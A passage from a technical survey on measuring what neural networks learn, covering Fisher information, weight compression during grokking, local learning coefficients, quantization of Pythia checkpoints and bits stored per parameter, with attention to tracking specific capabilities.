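The measured distances mostly agreed with intuition. The distance from CIFAR-100 to MNIST was shorter than the distance back, and inverting the colors of clothing images gave a task very close to the original. A related method, Task2Vec, used Fisher information to map hundreds of datasets, and species-identification tasks largely grouped by taxonomy. Across those tasks, a higher Fisher trace went with a higher test error, so the trace reflected the difficulty of the task rather than how well the network did it.

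The computable version lacks some properties of a true distance. It also leaves out the path training has to follow. Blurred and sharp versions of the same photographs are intuitively close, yet a network trained too long on the blurred ones can't fully adapt to the sharp ones. Achille and colleagues therefore treat the distance as a lower bound on the difficulty of transfer. A short distance from a model's existing skills to a dangerous one would not show that fine-tuning could easily teach the dangerous skill.

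### Infinite information and rescaled weights

If training is deterministic, the weights are an exact function of the dataset, and the mutual information between the two can be infinite when both are continuous. On a real computer it is finite, but if no two datasets lead to exactly the same weights, it equals the full entropy of the dataset, however little the network has learned.

Achille and colleagues reply that the noise in their definition is hypothetical and represents changes in the weights that are too small to matter. Including this noise makes the information finite, but its value then depends on the noise chosen. They derive an approximation to the mutual information that depends on the Fisher matrix and on how far the final weights move when the training data change. In one demonstration, they trained a network twice to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, replacing a single image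 the second time. The difference between the two final sets of weights was small compared with the noise the network could tolerate, which suggests that the network had not memorized that image.

Rescaling is a harder problem. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Doubling every weight into such a unit and halving every weight out of it leaves the network's function the same, but the incoming weights now tolerate twice as much noise and the outgoing weights half as much. For a unit with 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, half the log-determinant falls by 90 bits, even though the network still computes the same function. A fixed Gaussian prior doesn't remove the problem, because it also depends on how the weights are scaled.

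*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) measures each change in a weight relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. This cancels the effect of rescaling a whole matrix, but it doesn't fully cancel the effect of rescaling a single unit, because that barely changes the typical size of the matrix's weights.

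### Estimates for language models

The Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every weight. For language models with billions of weights, it can have 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> entries, according to *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026). Even the part that belongs to a single weight matrix is too large to store, according to *FisherEdit* (2026). In *Estimating Hessian Log-Determinants without Forming the Hessian Matrix* (November 2026), Zhang and Spall estimated a log-determinant from function values alone, with an error below 1 percent. Their largest example with that accuracy had 3,002 parameters.

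Researchers therefore often keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, as *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) does to compare the layers of language models. The diagonal is easy to estimate from squared gradients, but it omits all interactions between weights. The product of the diagonal entries is never smaller than the determinant, so this approximation can overstate the log-determinant but never understate it. For example, if the model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, the approximation counts both weights as constrained, even though only their sum is.

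Much of this work uses Fisher information to choose data or protect weights, not to measure learning. *FisherSFT* (2025) selects fine-tuning examples that maximize a log-determinant. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) found that 70 to 78 percent of the weights with the highest Fisher values were still in that group at later checkpoints. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) treats high-Fisher directions as the ones that hold a model's capability, and a fall in Fisher information along them as forgetting. That interpretation needs separate evidence, because Fisher information fell in the critical-period experiments while accuracy improved.

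In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the total information in a language model's weights without forming the matrix. They moved the weights in random directions until the predictions had changed by 0.01 nats, and used the distances to estimate the volume of the region where the model behaves almost the same. For a quadratic loss, the logarithm of this volume is minus half the matrix's log-determinant, plus a constant. They weighted the volume by the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the network, which gives the probability of drawing an equivalent model at random. The information is the negative logarithm of this probability.

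For Pythia 31M, which has about 31 million parameters, the probability was one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter, which is more than the 32 a standard file uses. Either the prior is a poor code for trained weights or the estimate is much too high. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close the estimate is to the true value. Their method tends to underestimate the volume and so overstate the information. A cutoff ten times smaller would add about 50 million bits.

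The estimate rose throughout the training of Pythia 31M, quickly at first and then smoothly. But Scherlis and Belrose compared it with the number of training steps, not with scores on any task. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are also a reason not to treat more information as more ability. A network deliberately trained to do badly on certain held-out images had less information than a normal network for much of training, but ended with more.

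Ji and colleagues came closer to testing whether Fisher information follows a particular skill. They studied how Pythia-1B learned to close nested brackets, using all 154 released checkpoints and 144 components (the attention heads and MLP layers). For each component, they measured the Fisher information on bracket problems and how much the predictions changed when they set its output to zero. Between neighboring checkpoints, changes in the Fisher trace and in this effect had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation reflected a trend shared by the whole model, so a rising trace was weak evidence about which component was learning the skill. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the information in the weights, was more specific to each component. It followed changes in effect across components generally, but not the growth of components already established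 in the bracket circuit.

A Fisher matrix computed on general text can also give little weight to rare knowledge. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) estimated the matrix for MLP layers of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 from about 20 million tokens. They approximated each layer's part of the matrix as a product of two much smaller matrices. Then they removed the directions with the lowest Fisher values from three layers, keeping 60 percent of the total curvature.

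Logical reasoning kept 95 to 106 percent of its original score, recall of facts without a source text kept 74 to 86 percent, mathematics kept 66 to 74 percent, and recitation of memorized passages kept only 3 to 16 percent. Merullo and colleagues explain that each memorized passage depends sharply on a few directions, but different passages depend on different ones, so each direction looks nearly flat on average. Factual recall fell most for rare kinds of fact, and accuracy at naming companies' chief executives dropped by 78 percent. An evaluator concerned with one dangerous subject would therefore need to compute Fisher information on text about that subject, as Ji and colleagues did with brackets.

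## Compressing a network as it moves from memorizing to generalizing

Scherlis and Belrose's estimate of the information in Pythia 31M came to more bits than an ordinary file uses to store the model. Compressing the weights into a file avoids this problem, because the file's size is an upper bound on the bits needed to describe its contents. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tracked the size of such a file while small networks first memorized their training data and much later learned the rule behind the data.

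Alethea Power and colleagues reported this kind of delayed learning in 2022 and named it grokking. The usual task is modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by a prime. In an example from DeMoss and colleagues, a small transformer answers all its training equations correctly after a few hundred steps but doesn't generalize to unseen equations until around step 100,000. Because memorization and generalization happen so far apart, researchers can see how a measure changes during each.

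### Coarsening the weights before compressing them

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers with one or two layers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Each task has about 12,800 equations. The networks trained on 20 percent of them for addition and multiplication, and on 30 percent for subtraction and division. Each answer takes 6.8 bits to store, so a table of answers to 20 percent of the equations takes about 17,400 bits, or 2.2 kilobytes. A program that calculates the remainder is much shorter. A network that switched from the table to the rule could therefore become simpler and more capable at the same time.

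Trained weights also contain a lot of random detail from initialization and training, which doesn't compress. The procedure removes as much of it as the training loss allows:

1. Choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and a spacing Δ.
2. Split each weight matrix into components ordered by strength (its singular values), and keep just enough of the strongest to make up a fraction τ of the total strength.
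3. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
4. Measure the training loss again, and reject this version if the loss has changed by ε or more.
5. Otherwise, compress the numbers with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program, and record the size.

A search algorithm uses the results to choose the next τ and Δ, and the size of the smallest file it finds is the estimate of complexity. Dropping components can save a lot of space. A 128 by 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but storing ten of its components takes only about 6,400 numbers.

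The main results use ε = 1. If the loss is in nats, as it usually is, this allows about 1.4 extra bits per answer, which is generous when guessing takes 6.8 bits. Other tolerances changed the file sizes but not the overall pattern.

### Complexity during grokking

In all four tasks, complexity rose as the networks memorized. In networks trained with regularization, which is pressure toward simpler solutions, it then fell as accuracy on unseen equations rose. Without regularization, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalized.

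The regularizer had three parts. Weight decay kept the weights small. Random noise, added to the weights at each training step, stopped the network from storing information in their finer digits. The third part was a penalty on the spectral entropy

$$H_{\text{svd}} = -\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \ln \bar\sigma_i,$$

where the σ̄<sub>i</sub> are a matrix's singular values, scaled to add up to one. The exponential of this entropy is the matrix's effective rank. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and one that dwarfs the rest gives a rank close to 1. Weight decay alone also led to grokking, but the full regularizer produced smaller files. This is partly by design, because the noise and the penalty favor the coarse, low-rank weights that the procedure compresses best.

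A developer monitoring a model's capabilities therefore can't interpret a rise or fall in complexity alone. An alarm for rising complexity would have gone off while these networks were memorizing and stayed silent while they learned to do arithmetic. An alarm for falling complexity would also be unreliable, since a network whose weights had all decayed to zero would compress best of all. To tell these cases apart, the developer would need to test the model on unseen problems, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

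The effective rank of a network's weights may also fall too late to predict generalization. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. Every network fit its training data within 250 steps, and those that generalized reached 95 percent accuracy on unseen equations between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of a central weight matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95 percent, whether it got there early or late. The total fall was about 60 percent in networks that generalized and 15 to 23 percent in those that only memorized.

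DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity drives grokking. If so, imposing a low rank from the start should make networks generalize sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tried this on the same matrix, and it never helped on average. Limiting the rank of the embedding matrix, which converts input numbers into vectors, stopped 15 of 20 networks from generalizing at all. They conclude that compression is a sign of grokking rather than its cause. However, effective rank and compressed file size are different measures, so file size might fall earlier.

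They also found that growing confidence can look like compression. In a simpler network without attention, the number of components of one matrix needed to preserve test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 out of 128. But keeping the outputs within 10 percent of their original values still took at least 122. The gap between the correct answer's score and the others had grown, so larger errors in the outputs no longer changed which answer scored highest. A tolerance based on loss, like the one DeMoss and colleagues use, might be subject to a milder version of this effect.

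The total size of the weights is an even less reliable guide. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) describes 14 runs with delayed generalization, and in all of them the weights were smaller at generalization than at memorization, with a median ratio of 0.42. But in Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network, the weights kept growing long after the network had generalized.

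### When a network memorizes first

A network goes through a separate memorizing phase only if it memorizes faster than it generalizes, and whether it does depends on its size. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the equations for division modulo a prime. To measure capacity, they trained the same kind of model on random labels, much as Tan and colleagues did with random tokens. Capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter, a fifth of what Tan and colleagues found with full fine-tuning of another model, so the constant depends on the set-up. For the prime 113, the training answers take about 43,000 bits, which is roughly the capacity of a model with 55,000 parameters.

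Grokking might be expected to begin at that size, but models well above it still generalized without delay. Song and Ye explain this as a race between two timescales. One is the number of epochs a model needs to reach 99 percent accuracy on unseen equations, and the other is the number it needs to fit equally many random labels. The memorization time depends on *f*, the fraction of the model's capacity that the labels would fill:

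$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\, e^{11.1 f}.$$

At *f* = 0.4, memorization takes about 1,000 epochs. Doubling the model's size cuts this to about 110 epochs, but cuts the generalization time only by about half. Above a certain size, memorization is therefore faster than generalization.

Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times cross had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which grokking began, though grokking began in models about a third smaller than predicted. The fitted curves also implied that no model of any size would consistently grok for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found five exceptions at primes from 173 to 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The predictions need recalibrating for each training set-up, and tests with deeper models were inconclusive.

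They did not compress their models' weights. A model that generalizes without memorizing first might never show a peak in complexity, so the lack of a peak would not mean that it had learned nothing general.

### How loose the bound is

A compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the coarsened weights, so their combined length is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of those weights. It is not a bound for the original weights, which contain more detail.

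The bound is probably far from tight. The one-layer transformers have over 200,000 weights, or about 0.8 megabytes at 32 bits each. DeMoss and colleagues report compressing them 30 to 40 times better than naive methods, which suggests files of 20 to 27 kilobytes, about ten times the size of the table of training answers. With so few training equations, the file would have to be smaller than about 0.9 kilobytes for the usual generalization bound to rule anything out, and they acknowledge that none of their networks compressed to a small enough size.

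The curves show how well one practical method compresses the weights. The true Kolmogorov complexity might not rise and fall, because a short program could recreate the exact weights at any point in training by repeating a deterministic run, as with AlphaZero.

A weaker compression method can miss the rise and fall in compressed size. When DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2 on the original weights, the file size stayed roughly flat throughout training. Rounding the weights without dropping components produced files about twice as large as the full procedure did, and it missed the rise and fall in networks trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay alone.

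With another method, measured complexity can even change in the opposite direction early in training. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) round the weights and separate their binary digits into layers, from most to least significant. They cut each layer into four-by-four blocks and look up how often small simulated computers print each block. Blocks that are printed often count as simple. By this measure, complexity falls as networks learn and rises when they overfit. The results probably differ because this method counts random initial weights as complex, whereas the other procedure's loss tolerance lets it discard most of their detail. The blocks are also too small to reveal many larger patterns.

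### Short descriptions that training does not find

Theory gives some reason to expect training to favor simple programs. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and have weights of fixed precision. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest weight penalty of any such transformer that computes the function grows as K / log₂ K. Weight decay therefore favors short programs, but only if training finds the best possible weights.

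A small weight can hold a lot of information in its digits unless its precision is fixed. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) started from networks that already solved simple language tasks perfectly. One network, for balanced parentheses, took 113 bits to describe. An evolutionary search that penalized squared weights turned it into a network of 1,140 bits, with a test loss 10.7 percent above the optimum. When the search penalized description length instead, the network stayed at 113 bits and its test loss was almost exactly optimal. The paper's measure of description length isn't differentiable, so gradient descent can't minimize it.

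Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, developed a differentiable alternative with a theoretical guarantee. They call a family of codes asymptotically optimal if, as the transformer's layers and context length grow, the shortest message for labels Y given inputs X approaches

$$\min_f \big[K(f) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; f)\big],$$

up to a constant, where *f* ranges over all computable models. This is the best two-part code in which the model can be any program. They prove that such codes exist for transformers by building one that runs a program stored in its prompt. The program's length then determines the number of bits needed for the weights, again up to a constant. One of these codes is a variational code that gradient descent can minimize. The guarantee concerns only the shortest possible message, and for a real dataset the constant could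 be large.

Shaw and colleagues tested this code on parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. A solution they built by hand took 870 bits and was always right on strings longer than those in training. A network trained from random weights with the same objective fit the training data perfectly, but it took 2.8 million bits and was right on 60 percent of longer strings. The hand-built solution scored much better on the objective, but the optimizer didn't find it. A long measured description may therefore reflect a failure of optimization rather than a complex task.

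### Evidence from large language models

The clearest evidence that the compressed size of a network's weights rises and falls during training comes from small networks trained on the same equations thousands of times. Language models train on most of their text about once. Researchers have found similar patterns in them, but mainly in quantities other than compressed size.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, estimated how much information the internal representations of OLMo2 models contain about the input text and about the text that follows. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, the representations first gained information, then lost some of their information about the input around the time the loss began to level off. The 1-billion-parameter model never compressed much. Across 47 open models, the ratio of information about the following text to information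 about the input correlated at 0.52 with benchmark scores.

The timing of memorization is less clear. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a phase in which representations spread out, followed by one in which they contract. Memorization of short phrases peaked late in the first phase, while accuracy on a task requiring longer context improved mostly in the second. But *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that memorization and generalization emerged in parallel, around step 5,000.

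Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, found delayed generalization within individual groups of data. They studied OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Accuracy on test questions related to a group of training texts improved after the loss on those texts had leveled off, with longer delays for harder material. The routes that different texts took through the experts first diverged and then became more alike. The average difference between routes correlated with test accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98. These figures come from at most ten checkpoints, all after accuracy had begun to rise steadily, so almost any quantity with a steady trend would correlate strongly. If skills generalize at different times, a single compressed size for the whole model could hide the change in any one of them.

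## Quantizing Pythia checkpoints to measure their complexity

DeMoss and colleagues rounded the weights of small networks as one step in compressing them. Rounding, or quantization, also works on large language models, and companies routinely use it to save memory. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues measured how coarsely they could round the weights of Pythia models at different points in training. They compared the results with estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of complexity that a theorem relates to description length.

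### Volume instead of parameter count

The number of parameters overstates a network's complexity when many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*. To output six times the input, it can use 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair whose product is 6. A sender only needs to describe that product, even though the network has two weights.

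Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is invertible. Other models are singular, as neural networks generally are. The classical formula of (*d*/2) log *n* bits for describing *d* parameters, given *n* examples, holds only for regular models.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed a replacement for *d*/2, based on Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. Let *w*\* be a set of trained weights at a local minimum of the expected loss. V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks,

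$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the LLC. The multiplicity *m* is a whole number that makes a smaller correction, and *c* is a constant. A low LLC means the volume shrinks slowly, so a sender can specify good weights with few bits.

The table gives the number of bits for three invented loss functions of two weights, with each weight between −1 and 1. The number of bits is −log₂ of the fraction of the square of possible weights that lies within the tolerance.

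| Loss above the minimum | LLC | Bits at ε = 0.0001 | Bits at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² | 1 | 13.6 | 20.3 |
| *a*² | 1/2 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| *a*²*b*⁴ | 1/4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Making the tolerance a hundred times tighter adds about 6.6 bits times the LLC. If the loss is *a*² + *b*², both weights matter and the LLC is *d*/2, as in any regular model. If the loss is *a*², the weight *b* has no effect, so the LLC is lower. If the loss is *a*²*b*⁴, the LLC is lower still, because either weight can take any value when the other is zero and the loss is also very flat near *b* = 0.

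The LLC also avoids the rescaling problem of Fisher information. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof that the LLC stays the same under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates, which include such rescaling.

### A two-part code for singular models

Urdshals and colleagues connect the LLC to description length through redundancy, the number of bits by which a message exceeds one encoded with the true distribution of the data. They prove that there is a two-part code with redundancy

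$$R_n = \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1),$$

where the last term stays bounded as *n* grows. For a regular model this reduces to (*d*/2) log *n*. With 1,000 weights and a million examples, the leading term is about 10,000 bits for a regular model and about 2,000 bits for a singular one with a learning coefficient of 100.

To build the code, the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the network can express is within a divergence of ε from some entry. An entry's codeword has length −log of the fraction of weight space whose distributions are within ε of that entry, so distributions that many weight settings can produce get short codewords. A smaller ε makes the codewords longer but wastes fewer bits on each example. The best balance is an ε proportional to 1/*n*. The total waste over all *n* examples is then bounded, and the codeword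 takes about −log V(1/*n*) bits, which gives the λ log *n* term.

This is an existence proof, because nobody can compute these volumes for a large network. It assumes that the network can express the true distribution exactly and that the examples are independent. Tokens in a text depend on each other, so Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each context-length chunk as one example. They call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language and say the framework doesn't yet explain abilities gained through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

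As with other two-part codes, more data can justify a more complex solution. For example, a solution with a loss of 0.49 nats and an LLC of 100 gives a shorter message than one with a loss of 0.50 nats and an LLC of 10 only when there are more than about 100,000 examples. Theory supports this kind of switch from simpler to more complex solutions in Bayesian learning, but the evidence for it in ordinary gradient training is experimental.

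### Rounding the weights

The experiments used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each checkpoint, Urdshals and colleagues clipped the weights to a range from −*m* to *m* (here *m* is a cutoff, not the multiplicity) and rounded them to evenly spaced levels. They chose the cutoff that gave the lowest loss after rounding, then looked for the smallest number of levels at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5. A checkpoint that needs more levels is less compressible.

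To estimate the LLC, they started from the trained weights and took many noisy gradient steps, with a force pulling the weights back toward the start. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big),$$

where the expectation is the average loss at the sampled weights and *n*β, which they set to 30, controls how strongly the loss restrains the sampling. A large rise in loss means that few nearby weights are as good as the trained ones. They used four sampling runs of 100 or 200 steps each. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

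For each model, the number of levels rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC over a wide range of checkpoints, with an R² of about 0.98 or higher. Urdshals and colleagues present this as support for both measures, since nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer.

The researchers excluded all checkpoints after step 90,000 from the fits because the original training runs seemed unstable, and rounding failed at step 90,000 for two of the smallest models. They also omitted points in the remaining range that did not follow the line. The R² values therefore describe only the stretches of training where the relation is linear.

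Other ways of damaging the weights gave less regular results. When the researchers kept only the strongest components of selected weight matrices, the fraction of parameters a model needed mostly rose with the LLC, but it leveled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Adding random noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected results. Adding noise of the same size to every weight gave more complicated results, probably because the weights changed in size during training. That is a concern because the LLC is defined using a volume that depends on absolute distances.

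### From volume to rounding levels

Urdshals and colleagues give an informal argument for why rounding should track the LLC. If the levels are a distance *h* apart, rounding can move the weights anywhere within a cell of volume roughly *h*<sup>*d*</sup>. Requiring this volume to be no larger than V(ε) gives the number of bits per weight,

$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

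The formula makes the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, linear in the LLC, but the plots show the number of levels itself. A good straight-line fit isn't enough to determine which of the two is linear, because an exponential curve that doubles over the measured range would also fit a straight line with an R² of 0.99.

The formula also predicts far too small an effect, which is a more serious problem. The volume law holds only as the tolerance approaches zero, whereas a loss increase of 0.5 nats per token lowers the model's typical probability for the right token by 39 percent. At ε = 0.5 the logarithm in the formula equals one, so the predicted number of bits per weight is λ/*d*. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds, and for a model with a billion weights and an LLC of 300, the formula gives 0.0000003 bits per weight. Even doubling the LLC would not visibly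 change the number of levels. The measured slope must come from something the formula leaves out, unless the true LLCs are millions of times larger than the estimates.

Comparing volumes also ignores the shape of the region. In the example where only *a* matters, the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight, or ten levels, at a tolerance of 0.0001. But rounding to ten levels across a range of 2 can move *a* by 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. Staying within the tolerance takes about 100 levels, as many as when both weights matter. A uniform grid can't save bits on the weight that doesn't affect the loss, because it gives every weight the same spacing.

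In a large network, rounding errors act roughly like independent noise in each weight. This noise raises a quadratic loss by *h*²/24 times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The trace can be the same whether a few directions are steeply curved and the rest are flat, or all are moderately curved. Rounding would then measure total curvature instead of volume.

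### How good the LLC estimates are

If an LLC estimate of 300 were accurate, the leading term of the model's description length would be about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, for 100 million chunks of text. Urdshals and colleagues list such low values among the serious problems with current estimates.

The sampling settings may be responsible. If the formula uses the ordinary per-token loss, an estimate of 100 with *n*β at 30 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 3.3 nats per token above that of the trained model. Uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, so for a model with a trained loss of 2.5, even weights that produced uniform guesses would give an estimate of only about 250. Samples this far from the trained weights provide little information about the region immediately around them.

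The pull toward the starting point also affects the LLC estimate. For a quadratic loss, each constrained direction should add 1/2 to the LLC, but with these settings a direction of curvature κ adds κ/(2κ + 20), which is close to κ/20 when κ is well below 10. The estimate is then nearly proportional to the trace of the Hessian, which also governs rounding errors, so the two measures could agree even if neither followed the true LLC. This is only a possibility, because the loss is unlikely to be quadratic over such distances.

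In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) calculated exact LLCs for networks with only two free parameters, which every layer shares. When the units square their inputs, the LLC falls from 3/4 with one layer to 3/124 with five, so adding layers makes these networks simpler. Sampling underestimated the LLC by 10 percent for one layer and by 75 percent for five.

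Sampling could also rank networks in the wrong order. In two-layer networks, the true LLC was 0.188 when units cubed their inputs and 0.15 when they raised them to the fourth power, but the estimates were 0.081 and 0.093. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used one fixed group of settings, and tuning might have reduced the errors. Large transformers have no exact values to tune against. Urdshals and colleagues kept the settings fixed across each model's checkpoints, hypothesizing that the bias then doesn't affect comparisons over time.

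### Training time and the learning rate

The LLC estimate and the number of levels both rise with training in most Pythia models. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the number of levels against the training step and got curves much like those for the LLC. They did not test whether the LLC predicts compressibility better than the training step or the loss does. A stronger test would compare models with the same loss but different training settings. Another would correlate changes between neighboring checkpoints, as Ji and colleagues did for Fisher information.

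The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a likely common cause. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured quantization error at hundreds of checkpoints from six open model families. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained on about ten trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. After an early rise, its quantization error stayed nearly flat during this phase, then jumped when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end of training.

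Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced the jump in a 160-million-parameter model. They lowered the learning rate at different points between 12 and 100 billion tokens, and the quantization error afterward was about the same each time. Models trained with higher learning rates were easier to quantize at a similar loss. The trace of the Hessian followed the same pattern as the quantization error, staying flat while the learning rate was constant and rising when the learning rate fell.

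Pythia's developers lowered the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve, so its checkpoints can't separate the effect of more data from that of a lower learning rate. A developer who used quantization to track learning could see complexity rise sharply just because a run was ending. Later training stages can also raise or lower the measured complexity. In SmolLM3, training on longer contexts reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, training on general reasoning increased it considerably, and supervised fine-tuning reduced it again. Averaging the weights of two checkpoints produced a model that was damaged less than either of them.

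### Compressed size and generalization

Researchers can use a quantized model's file size in generalization bounds even if it is a poor measure of learning. The bound that applied to requential codes also applies here, because a receiver can decode the file without the training data. In 2024, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, by Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, extended such bounds to models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its bound counts tokens as examples, where earlier bounds counted whole documents. Tokens are far more numerous, so the bound allows much larger files. It limits the expected loss on new next tokens in contexts from the training data, but doesn't directly limit the loss in unfamiliar contexts.

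With weights rounded to 2 bits, the bounds for LLaMA2 were 4.28 bits per token for the 7-billion-parameter model, 4.51 for the 13-billion one and 6.39 for the 70-billion one. These bounds are informative because random guessing takes 14.97 bits, but they rank the models in the wrong order, since the larger ones had lower training losses. The complexity penalty grows with the square root of the file size, so ten times as many parameters roughly triple it, and the improvement in training loss is too small to offset the increase.

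Lotfi and colleagues also used quantization to separate memorization from structure. They trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas, and others on random sequences of the same numbers. With fewer rounding levels, accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the structured ones. Compression could thus help show what kind of knowledge a model holds.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derived a bound on the gap between training and test loss that gets tighter as models grow. They assumed about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is close to the best use of a fixed amount of compute. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, the model's file size per training token then stays constant. Two other terms in the bound, the variation in loss from token to token and the damage from quantization,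 shrink with scale. In a typical case with 3 bits per parameter, the bound allows a gap of about 1.8 nats per token, which is nearly as large as the training loss.

They also used prequential regret to estimate how much information the models had taken in. Across Pythia models, the estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters *N*, at about 600,000 × √*N* bits. Capacity grows faster, in proportion to *N*, because it is a fixed number of bits per parameter. The estimate is 19 bits per parameter for a model with a billion parameters and would fall to 1.9 for one with 100 billion.

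The trend is more credible than the amounts. At a billion parameters, the estimate is well above the 4 bits per parameter used for quantization. The two curves should cross at 20 to 30 billion parameters, beyond the largest Pythia model. If the trend holds, larger models will need fewer bits per parameter even though they have learned more in total, so bits per parameter would be a misleading way to compare models of different sizes.

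### Different capabilities under compression

The loss on general text also does not show differences between skills. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) measured how compression changed the loss on correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and question answering. They tested twelve public models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, either deleting the smallest 30 percent of the weights or rounding all weights to 4 bits. The most damaged skill differed between model families, and the size of the damage from the same compression method varied by a factor of about a hundred.

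Deleting more weights from Pythia checkpoints raised the losses for mathematics and programming along curves of the same shape, but sometimes lowered the loss for question answering. A model that seemed less compressible on average could therefore have become more compressible for one skill. As with Fisher information, a developer concerned about a dangerous skill would need to measure compressibility on data that require that skill. Urdshals and colleagues hope that such measurements could eventually bound how many bits a thief would have to copy to steal a particular capability.

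The damage from rounding rose abruptly as the bit width fell. When each output channel of a layer had its own scale, the damage was small at 4 or more bits per weight and large at 3 bits. When smaller groups of weights shared a scale, the damage at 3 bits depended on the group size. The bit width at which a skill fails is therefore a coarse measure, and it partly reflects the rounding method.

Cheng and colleagues also used a model's size, amount of training data and loss before compression to predict how much compression would damage it. For a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoint outside the range they had fitted, the predictions for mathematics were off by an average of 0.23 nats per token. Predicting the median damage to other checkpoints under the same compression settings, while ignoring the model's size and training data, reduced the average error to 0.05.

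## Counting the facts and the training text stored per parameter

The size of a compressed model limits how much information its weights can hold, but it doesn't show how much of that information came from the training data. Researchers can measure this by creating a dataset whose information content they know exactly, training a model on it, and testing how much the model reproduces. They measured about 2 bits per parameter with invented facts and about 3.6 with random strings.

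### Facts in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. They randomly chose each person's pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, which determined the city where the person worked. There are 2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 possible combinations, so one person's attributes contain 47.6 bits. They turned the attributes into text with 50 English sentence templates for each attribute.

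The average loss on this text would be a poor measure of knowledge, because most of the words belong to the templates. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore add up the loss only on names and attribute values. For N people, the number of bits the model has stored is approximately

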